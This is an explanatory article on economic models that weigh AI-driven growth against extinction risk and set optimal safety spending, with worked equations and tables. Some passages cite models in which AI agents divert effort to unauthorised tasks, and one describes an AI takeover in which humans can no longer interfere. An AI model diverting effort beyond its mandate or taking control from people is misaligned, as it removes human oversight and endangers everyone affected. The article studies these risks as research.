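# Economic models of catastrophic and systemic AI risk: what they capture and what data they need

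## What an economic model of AI risk is

An economic model of AI risk is a set of equations that links choices about artificial intelligence to the chance and size of very large losses. These choices include how fast companies build more capable systems, how much they or governments spend on safety, and how widely firms and households adopt the systems. Economists build such models because AI involves a tradeoff between things people want, such as higher incomes and survival, and because the losses would often fall on people other than those who gain.

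The modeller specifies a person or firm making a choice, what they want, and how the choice changes the risk. For instance, each extra year of running an advanced system might add one percentage point of risk. The modeller then assigns values to the equations' parameters and calculates the result. Depending on the question, this is a best choice (such as the share of national income to spend on safety), an equilibrium (a set of choices from which no participant gains by deviating alone), or a loss estimate (a probability paired with a sum of money or a number of deaths).

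Some conclusions follow from a model's equations whatever numbers are used, while others depend on a single number that nobody has measured. For this reason, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), one of the first papers to weigh AI-driven growth against the risk of extinction, offers its model as a way to see which forces matter rather than as a source of exact answers.

### The basic terms

In economics, utility measures how well off people are at a given level of consumption. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For example, a 99% chance of a life worth 10 units and a 1% chance of death, worth zero, has an expected utility of 9.9. As Jones points out, setting death at zero is an arbitrary choice of scale. Once a modeller has made that choice, ordinary life must have positive utility, or the model would rank death above living.

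Discounting gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a discount factor of 0.99 a year in its model of safety spending, so a benefit ten years away counts for about 90% as much as the same benefit today.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one death on average. The US federal government generally uses that figure when it sets health, safety and environmental rules, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). Economic models of AI risk use the VSL to work out what people would pay to avoid a given risk. Jones multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of death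 and gets a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). This assumes that the value people place on avoiding small risks to some of them also applies to a much larger risk to all of them at once.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* gives a clear example. In this 2026 model, firms delegate work to AI agents that may divert effort to an unauthorised task, and a loss that hits everyone becomes more likely as the total diverted effort rises. Investors in AI capacity consider their own exposure to that loss when they decide what to pay, but they treat its probability as fixed and so ignore the small amount that their own investment adds to it.

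Calibration means choosing a model's numbers from outside evidence or by assumption, whereas estimation infers them statistically from data. A car insurer can estimate accident rates from its claims, but an economist studying AI catastrophe has no comparable data and so calibrates. Calibrated numbers vary greatly in quality. In the 2025 paper, Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption, which he gets by dividing $10 million by consumption per head of $56,000. The same paper's baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of the extinction risk. He has no comparable evidence for that share, and he varies it from none to all. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his earlier paper "completely made up".

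### Hazard rates and survival over many years

A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, a world that has avoided the disaster so far has roughly a 1% chance of suffering it in the next year.

Write δ for the hazard rate and S(t) for the probability that the world is still intact at time t. To be intact a moment later, at t + dt, the world has to reach t and then escape the danger of that moment, which has probability δ dt. Hence

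S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − δ dt).

Subtracting S(t) from both sides and dividing by dt gives dS/dt = −δS. Survival falls at a rate proportional to whatever survival probability remains. The only function that behaves in this way and starts from certainty, S(0) = 1, is

S(T) = exp(−δT).

For a hazard of 1% a year over 40 years, the exponent is −0.01 × 40 = −0.4, and exp(−0.4) is about 0.67. Jones uses the same example, with a 67% chance of survival and a 33% chance of disaster. Multiplying 1% by 40 would give a 40% chance of disaster, which is too high because it keeps adding risk for years after a disaster has already happened. Compounding one year at a time, 0.99 to the power 40, gives a 66.9% chance of survival, so for small hazards it hardly matters whether we use yearly compounding or the exponential.

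A small disagreement about the annual hazard δ can lead to a large disagreement about the chance of survival. Over the same 40 years, a hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 96% chance of survival, and a hazard of 2% leaves 45%.

The formula also assumes that the hazard stays constant. If it changes, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces δT in the exponent. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, starts with the constant case, then examines how correlated risks, population growth and risky transitions affect the curve. For AI, a constant hazard is hard to defend except as a simplification, since the danger presumably depends on what the systems can do and how good the safeguards are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 model of two rival AI firms, for example, disaster becomes possible only once the more capable firm's technology exceeds what safety research can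 handle, and the hazard never falls as the gap widens.

Risk figures are also easy to misread when they cover different time periods. The 1% in Jones's 2023 paper is a yearly risk, which comes to about 9.5% over ten years. The baseline 1% in his 2025 paper is a one-time risk for a whole ten-year period, or about 0.1% a year, which is a tenth of the yearly risk in the 2023 paper.

With a discount rate ρ and a hazard δ, a payoff t years ahead has the weight exp(−(ρ + δ)t), so the chance of not surviving to receive the payoff has the same effect as extra impatience. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes Growiec and Prettner (2025) as finding that a higher existential risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing it.

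### What should happen, what will happen, and what it will cost

People who argue about AI risk often conflate three questions: what a single planner should do, what competing firms will do, and what loss an insurer or regulator should expect. The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

Suppose two AI companies can each develop fast or slowly. A company that goes fast earns an extra $10 billion a year, and society gains nothing beyond that. Each company that goes fast also raises that year's chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost $2 trillion in total, including $100 billion to each company.

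A planner, an imaginary decision maker who counts everybody's gains and losses, compares the $10 billion gain with 1% of the $2 trillion loss, or $20 billion, and keeps both companies slow. Each company compares the same $10 billion with 1% of its own $100 billion loss, or $1 billion, and goes fast whatever its rival does. An insurer who sees both going fast expects a 2% chance of disaster and an average loss of $40 billion a year. Nobody has made a mistake or disputes a fact. Under this structure, the companies never choose more caution than the planner, because they keep the whole gain and bear only part of the loss. But the planner's choice to keep them slow depends on the numbers, and if the disaster cost $500 billion in all, the planner would let both go fast.

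Jones's two models, one about how long to run a risky AI and one about how much to spend on making it safer, are planner's problems. According to the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's notes on his talk, *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (2025), the planner maximises the probability of survival times the utility from consumption. A single "representative" person stands in for the whole population, so the models exclude conflict between people by assumption.

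Race models predict what firms will do when they choose between speed and safety and gain from arriving first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each of two firms picks a speed at every date, from a full pause to full-speed racing. Each cares about its own future profits, discounted and weighted by the probability that no disaster has yet ended profits for both. Under certain conditions on risk and discounting, the analysis rules out every outcome except both firms racing forever. Such an equilibrium is a prediction about behaviour, not a recommendation. When participants act on beliefs about the danger, equilibrium also requires those beliefs to match the outcome. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, the probability of loss that results from the AI agents' choices must equal the probability they anticipated when they chose.

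An insurer takes behaviour as given and asks how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Regulators have begun to ask developers the same question. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI companies commit to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm for the risks it covers. The average loss alone is of limited use to anyone who has to pay. In the example, the average of $40 billion a year comes from a one-in-fifty chance each year of owing $2 trillion, and an insurer that set aside only the average would be bankrupt when the claim came.

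What governments do can differ greatly from what a planner should do. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's spending model, Chevalier (2025) notes that Jones does not say who would do the spending. If national governments did it, each would pay the full cost of its safety work while much of the benefit went abroad, so each would have a reason to wait for the others. She tests the point on defence against asteroids, which also threaten everyone. By her rough calculation, US spending of some $3 billion cut the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the American population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of around $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones for a ten-year horizon.

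Free-riding and poor public understanding of small probabilities may hold spending down. Chevalier raises another possibility, that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case the VSL is the wrong price to use. Her calculation relies on guesses about how well the asteroid programme works and cannot distinguish between these explanations. But it does give good reason not to treat a planner's optimal spending as a forecast of actual budgets.

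### Catastrophic, existential and systemic risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of a very large loss of life or wealth, though authors set different thresholds. By the figures Jones uses, Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people, with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. It was a catastrophe by most standards but never came close to ending humanity.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Jones's models cover only extinction, in which everyone dies and utility drops to zero. They leave out other outcomes that fit the definition, such as people surviving under a tyranny that can never be overthrown. His 2025 baseline also gives no weight to future generations, so it counts only the deaths of people now alive, a much smaller loss than philosophers usually have in mind when they discuss existential risk.

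In economics, systemic risk is the chance that a failure spreads through connected firms, markets or institutions. If many banks price loans with the same AI model and the model goes wrong, they may all sell the same assets in the same week. The fall in prices would then hurt firms that never used the model. The total loss from such an episode may be modest, and a catastrophe may happen without any such spread.

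EU law uses "systemic" differently. Under the AI Act, as Kyrychenko and colleagues restate its definition, a systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks competently. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to propagate at scale across the value chain, from a model to the products built on it, but this does not require one firm's failure to bring down another. A model that gave many users dangerous help with making a pathogen seems to fit the Act's definition, while an economist would call the danger catastrophic, and systemic only if it also involved contagion.

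### Where the work comes from

Most components of these models predate concern about AI. The method of putting a monetary value on survival comes from the economics of valuing life, which Jones traces through Rosen (1988), Murphy and Topel (2003), Nordhaus (2003) and Hall and Jones (2007). Martin and Pindyck (2015, 2020) extended the value of a statistical life (VSL) to catastrophes. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) applied the method to Covid-19. Assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%, they found that society would be willing to pay 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the disease. Jones describes his AI spending model as similar to theirs.

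*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Weitzman (2009) and Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), from climate economics, as showing that deep uncertainty about catastrophic outcomes justifies aggressive precaution, because the standard expected-utility calculation fails under such uncertainty. Race models come from the study of patent races, in which firms compete to finish an invention first and the winner takes most of the reward. The work on spreading failures borrows from research on financial stability, where economists had long studied how one bank's losses cause losses at others.

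A common agenda came late, in November 2024, when Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal circulated *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft that grew out of a workshop at Asilomar that March. Transformative AI means systems that would change the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, in much less time. Two of the draft's sixteen questions concern safety: how to balance the economic benefits against risks that may include existential ones, and what economists can contribute to keeping AI in line with what people want. The draft treats racing as a textbook externality that occurs among researchers trying to advance their careers, among laboratories within a country, and among countries. It also defends using theory on practical grounds, because a technology that breaks with the past leaves little relevant history to study. Korinek (2024), in a research summary with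 the same title, presents the agenda alongside his own work on growth, wages and the distribution of income, subjects that had received much more attention from economists than catastrophe had.

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) then reissued the draft as *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, organised around nine "Grand Challenges" that include safety risks. *Communications of the ACM* published it in its 2026 volume. They also organised a conference at Stanford in September 2025, where they told contributors to assume that transformative AI exists and work out what follows. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, their introduction to the conference volume, presents sixteen papers, the last of which is Jones's paper on safety spending.

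## Weighing faster growth against catastrophe

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) models a planner who decides only how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. The figures below come from Jones's 2023 working paper of the same name.

While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and humanity faces a hazard rate δ. After T years consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀ × exp(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is exp(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The planner picks T, humanity either survives or dies out, and any survivors consume c for ever after. With N people and a discount rate ρ, expected welfare is

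EU = exp(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀ exp(gT)).

Running the AI slightly longer adds a probability δ of losing u(c), the utility of being alive. It also raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit of consumption is worth u′(c), the marginal utility. At the best stopping point the two balance, so δu(c) = g × c × u′(c). Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the rule

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ.

N and ρ cancel out, so neither the size of the population nor the planner's patience affects the answer.

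The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. He divides this by consumption of around $40,000 per person and gets roughly six. The planner runs the AI as long as v is below g/δ. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the AI runs until v rises from six to ten. If δ is 2%, the threshold is five, which v already exceeds, so the planner doesn't run the AI.

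### From the rule to the numbers

How fast v climbs depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one with constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

γ is the risk aversion coefficient, and a higher γ means the value of extra consumption falls faster as consumption rises. The constant ū ensures that the model values being alive above being dead. Jones sets today's consumption at 1, then chooses ū for each γ so that v equals six today.

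With log utility (γ = 1), marginal utility is 1/c, so u′(c)c = 1 and v(c) = ū + log c. Today log c is zero, so ū = 6. The planner stops when 6 + log c = 10, at c = exp(4), or about 55 times today's consumption. At 10% growth this takes 4/0.10 = 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time at a 1% hazard is 33%.

With γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c and marginal utility is 1/c², so v(c) = ūc − 1. For v to equal 6 today, when c = 1, ū must be 7. The planner stops when v reaches 10, so 7c − 1 = 10 and c = 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption grows by that 57% in only log(1.57)/0.10 = 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction over the period.

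| γ | Years of AI (δ = 1%) | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Chance of extinction | Years of AI (δ = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40.0 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

The coefficient γ affects how long the planner runs the AI, but not whether to start. Every version begins with v = 6, so at 10% growth the planner starts only if the hazard is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Near that threshold, the value of v matters a good deal. Jones's 2025 paper puts consumption per head at $56,000 instead of $40,000. If a year of life is still valued at $250,000, v falls to about 4.5. At a 2% hazard, the planner would not start with v = 6, but with v = 4.5 runs the AI for about five years under log utility and about one year with γ = 2.

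More oddly, under log utility the planner accepts a higher total risk of extinction when AI becomes safer. If engineers halve the hazard from 1% to 0.5% a year, the target for v doubles to 20, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, and the accepted chance of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. The extra years of growth add more risk than the lower hazard removes. With γ = 2, the same improvement raises the accepted risk only slightly, from 4.4% to 5.3%.

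Jones's simple model allows no growth once the AI is off, which overstates the benefit of running the AI. A forum post for effective altruists, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the AI period and spreads the risk over time. With these changes, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 in the case that changes most, and in another case the planner no longer switches the AI on. The change is modest when the AI grows the economy very fast, because people are by then so rich that a further 2% a year adds little.

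The post also considers a six-month pause for safety research. It assumes 30% growth under AI and a 1% hazard, which the pause would cut to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare if extra consumption loses value slowly as people get richer and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. Otherwise it lowers welfare. Because the sizes of these cuts are assumed, the exercise is more useful for showing what a pause would have to achieve than for deciding whether to have one. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) instead base the case for delay on harms that society cannot easily reverse.

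### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption (c = 1) and never exceeds 7. By this measure, the average American already has six sevenths of the utility that consumption can provide. A planner who could otherwise keep today's consumption forever would accept at most a one-in-seven risk of catastrophe in exchange for infinite consumption, since a six-sevenths chance of 7 is worth 6. Log utility has no ceiling, because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

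This is why the model's results depend so heavily on γ. Economists estimate it largely from how people handle ordinary changes in income, but the model applies it to consumption 55 times today's, a level nobody has experienced. When consumption doubles, the dollar value of a year of life rises about 2.2-fold under log utility and about 4.3-fold with γ = 2. Studies of what people at different incomes pay for safety could therefore narrow the range of plausible values for γ, at least for the incomes they cover.

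Jones's second model tests the ceiling more severely. It lets time pass, and it replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, for a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or jumps at once to infinity, which Jones calls a singularity. Mortality either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%. The planner adopts the AI if the chance of surviving the gamble times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

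δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI),

where δ* is a one-time probability.

For γ = 2, welfare per person alive today is 7/r − 1/(r + g), where r is an effective discount rate equal to 1% (for impatience net of births) plus the mortality rate. The first term is what welfare would be if utility were always at its upper limit, and the second is the welfare lost because consumption is finite.

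Without AI, r is 2% and g is 2%, so welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10% shrinks the second term to 8.3 and raises welfare to 341.7, which gives a cutoff of 4.9%. A singularity removes the second term, raising welfare to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%. Infinite wealth adds so little partly because of the ceiling and partly because people would have grown much richer even without AI.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
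|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or below, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%, so the planner takes any gamble short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to favour values of γ above 1.

### Longer lives reverse the cautious result

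Halving mortality lowers r from 2% to 1.5%. In the example with γ = 2, this raises the ceiling term from 350 to 467, and with 10% growth total welfare reaches 458. The cutoff for acceptable existential risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. The increase is large because extra years of life are not subject to the diminishing returns that limit the value of extra consumption. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units", because both concern whether people are alive. A planner who is cautious about existential risk because they value life highly will therefore also accept considerable risk to extend it.

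*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a similar argument by comparing the development of superintelligence to a dangerous operation. Surgery raises the patient's immediate risk of death, but success brings many more years in better health. The paper weighs both effects and considers it plausible that people alive now would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon.

The argument is sound only if the risky AI can deliver a large medical benefit that nothing else can. Jones assumes that mortality without AI stays at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine and safer, narrower AI lowered it to 0.75% while the risky system lowered it to 0.5%, the cutoff at γ = 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% to about 18%. It would fall further if society could wait for a safer system that offered the same cures. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk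 further, and only then apply calculations like his.

### Growiec and Prettner on acceptable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious figures. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes people out.) They assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. In a takeover, AI systems make the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere. They then trace several routes from takeover to extinction, some immediate and some delayed.

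The economy grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 5% to 40% with one. The planner uses the same family of utility functions as in Jones, with a risk aversion coefficient between 0.7 and 2 and a discount rate between 0.2% and 5%. Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and, as an optimistic assumption, growth of 30%. The table keeps their discount rate and growth rate fixed and varies the coefficient.

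| What the planner will tolerate | Log utility | Coefficient 1.5 | Coefficient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date of certain extinction | 42 years after takeover | 196 years | 379 years |
| One-time risk of extinction at takeover | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Ceiling on a yearly hazard that rises with consumption | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

They also try a hazard that rises without limit with the logarithm of consumption. With a coefficient of 1.5, the planner refuses the AI unless the effect of consumption on the hazard is almost exactly zero.

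The figure of 0.28% looks hard to reconcile with Jones, whose simple model would give about eight years of AI and an 8% chance of extinction with a coefficient of 1.5. Most of the difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, at which utility is zero, the same as death. Their results for log utility imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If annual consumption is $40,000 per person, a year of life is worth $17 million, while US regulators value an entire life at about $10 million.

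Suppose instead that today's consumption is 16 times the minimum. A year of life is then worth six years of consumption, as in Jones, and the formula that gave a tolerated risk of 0.28% now gives about 16%. Under log utility, the equivalent change raises the tolerated risk from 45% to about 59%. Risk aversion still makes a large difference, but the claim that a reasonable planner would tolerate almost no risk depends on a scaling choice that conflicts with how people value their own safety.

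They also ask how much consumption society would give up to remove the risk. They report results only for log utility, because with a higher coefficient the planner would give up nearly all consumption. To avoid a 10% chance of extinction at takeover, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. If there is also a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later, the share rises to 93.9%. If both chances are 1%, it is about 25%. These results do not depend much on the value of life. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the 87.5% falls to about 80%.

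Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less of a sacrifice than it sounds in an economy that grows by 30% a year, because consumption would return to today's level in about seven years. The calculation also assumes that money can remove the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety research is "colossal". Current spending is tiny compared with these sums, but how much a planner should spend also depends on how much risk the money would remove.

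### When the sums fail

A planner can compare two futures only if the expected utility of at least one of them is finite. In some of Growiec and Prettner's cases, both are infinite. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite even at ordinary growth rates, so the planner cannot tell whether a gamble on faster growth is better. With the same coefficient and a discount rate of 1%, welfare is finite without AI and infinite with it, so the planner accepts any one-time risk of catastrophe short of certainty.

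These failures come from unlimited gains, whereas Martin Weitzman's 2009 argument concerns losses. With γ = 2, marginal utility is 1/c², so it quadruples each time consumption halves. How much a planner should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption depends on the average of future marginal utility over all outcomes. That average is finite only if each further halving of consumption is eventually less than a quarter as likely as the one before.

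If future growth follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the average marginal utility of future consumption is finite, because the probabilities of extreme outcomes fall faster than marginal utility rises. But a planner has to infer the spread from limited experience, and must allow for the possibility that it is larger than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a distribution with a "fat" tail, where the probability of each further halving of consumption hardly shrinks. Since marginal utility quadruples with each halving, the average is infinite, and the planner ought to give up practically everything today for a little security tomorrow. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. The argument seems to apply especially well to AI, where there is even less experience to draw on than there is for the climate.

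William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem requires both a sufficiently fat tail and marginal utility that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the sum is finite. The second is doubtful, since people accept small risks of death for money every day, which they would not do if they placed infinite value on survival. Robert Pindyck added the same year that once a modeller caps marginal utility, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. The theorem also cannot show how to divide a budget among several threats if averting each one, such as an engineered pandemic, an asteroid or a hostile AI, is worth everything we have.

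Weitzman himself considered a cap tied to something like the value of a statistical life. With a cap, the sum is finite, but its size depends heavily on where the modeller sets the cap. This seems to be the part of his argument that still holds. It shows that the finite answer may come from an assumption about the worst outcomes rather than from evidence, though it does not show that society should spend without limit.

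The theorem doesn't apply to Jones's models because they assume that consumption never falls below today's level and that the worst outcome is death, with a utility of zero. These assumptions also prevent the models from representing a disaster that leaves people alive but destitute, or any fate worse than death.

### Made-up hazards

Jones invented his hazards of 1% and 2%, but his first model still shows that the total risk depends on the growth rate g and the hazard δ only through their ratio. An AI that grows the economy twice as fast and is twice as dangerous is run for half as long, which leaves the same chance of extinction. This matters because, as Jones points out, the AI most able to raise living standards is probably also the most dangerous.

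The second model reports a cutoff that readers can compare with their own probability of extinction, so it doesn't need to assume one. Growiec and Prettner take the same approach. It is reasonable, but the cutoff is itself uncertain, and readers still need a probability to compare with it. The cutoffs in Jones's table range from 1.9% to 95.1%, depending on γ and on medical benefits that are as speculative as the risk. The expert guesses that Growiec and Prettner collect range from zero to almost 100%, so they fall on both sides of every cutoff.

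### One person standing for rich and poor

Jones's representative person has average US consumption. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life, measured in years of a person's own consumption, is v = 7c − 1, where c is their consumption as a multiple of the average. Someone who consumes half the average therefore values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years.

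At 10% growth, the poorer of the two would accept a hazard of up to 4% a year, and the richer one less than 0.8%. Under log utility, their limits would be nearly the same, at 1.9% and 1.5%.

Jones draws the same conclusion in general terms in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. He suggests that poorer countries may tolerate more risk because extra money is worth more to the poor. He says the entrepreneurs who design AI systems may also tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner likewise worry that a few political leaders or company heads may take that risk on everyone's behalf.

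The formula also breaks down for the very poor. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which turns negative when consumption falls below a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, this means that such a life is worse than death. By Jones's comparison, living standards in the least developed countries are around a fiftieth of the American level. Log utility is still positive at that level, but it makes a one-in-three chance of extinction acceptable. The model's cautious answer therefore applies, at best, to people in rich countries, and a planner for the whole world would need a utility function that fits both ends of the income scale.

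### Future generations

Many people who worry about extinction care most about the people who would never be born. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that Jones's paper leaves out digital people and the vast future that extinction would prevent, and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction".

Jones does test giving the future more weight, by lowering the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45%. Consistent with the objection, the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 and no medical benefit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. But if the AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all the later generations would live longer too.

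Part of that jump comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones's second example avoids this by fixing the number of births each year instead. The AI doubles how long people live, so the population eventually doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility without discounting accepts a risk of up to 50%.

Growiec and Prettner find a similar split without any medical benefit. When they cut the discount rate from 3% to 0.2%, the tolerated one-time risk rises from 45% to 88% under log utility, but falls from 0.28% to 0.08% with a coefficient of 1.5. The effect of caring more about the future therefore depends on how much people value additional wealth and longer lives.

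Weighing growth against catastrophe also requires a view on how to value population size. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), assumes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and compares several ways of valuing the additional people. The acceptable risk of extinction is 52% if everyone's utility is simply added up, and 8% in a version where each additional person counts for less.

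Jones gives another reason for caution. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each individual faces the same odds in both cases. Many people feel that the first is much worse, since nobody would be left to recover, and a planner who agreed would set lower cutoffs throughout.

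## How much risk safety spending removes

Jones's 2024 model treats the danger of AI as fixed, so the planner can only decide how long to live with it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones takes the arrival of AI for granted and lets people pay to make it safer. The risk comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and the chance of extinction depends on what they spend:

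δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αNx).

Here x is spending per person and N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending. δ₀ is the chance of extinction with no spending, which Jones sets at 1%. φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and the remaining 1 − φ stays however much people spend. α determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises.

Few people have any intuition about α, so Jones uses ξ instead, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. He sets both φ and ξ to one half. Half of the 1% risk is then removable, and spending a year's GDP over the decade eliminates half of that, so total risk falls from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

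The planner spends until the last dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three factors. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. With a risk of 1% and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, he gets

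0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

or a little under 2% of GDP. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8% with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Making the risk ten times smaller and the spending ten times more effective leaves the product unchanged, and he has no data that would favour one pair over the other.

The best budget is far larger in the full model. At the baseline, it is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which removes two thirds of the removable risk.

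| Change from the baseline | Best budget, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
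| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The planner may spend less on safety when that spending is more effective, as well as when it is less effective. If spending a year's GDP on safety would remove 20% of the removable risk, safety is poor value and the planner spends less than in the baseline. The planner also spends less if it would remove 80%, because the smaller budget already removes 87% of the removable risk and little remains.

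Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn parameters. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, the effectiveness ξ from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the length of the period from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so hardly any runs fell in between. Jones chose these ranges and gave every value in each range the same weight without evidence that they are equally likely, so the shares of runs are not the odds that safety spending is worthwhile.

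### When the best budget is zero

A planner should spend nothing if even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. Differentiating the risk function at x = 0 shows that the first unit of spending lowers the risk by αNφδ₀. Multiply this by βV, the discounted value of the future that people would lose, and compare it with u′(y), the marginal utility of the consumption they give up. The planner spends nothing if

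αN × φδ₀βV/u′(y) < 1.

The second factor is people's willingness to pay (WTP) to eliminate all the removable risk, which Jones puts at 0.6 years of GDP in the baseline. For the first factor, he uses the approximation αN ≈ ξT, where T is the length of the period in years. The condition becomes ξT × WTP < 1. At the baseline, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the condition fails and the planner spends a lot.

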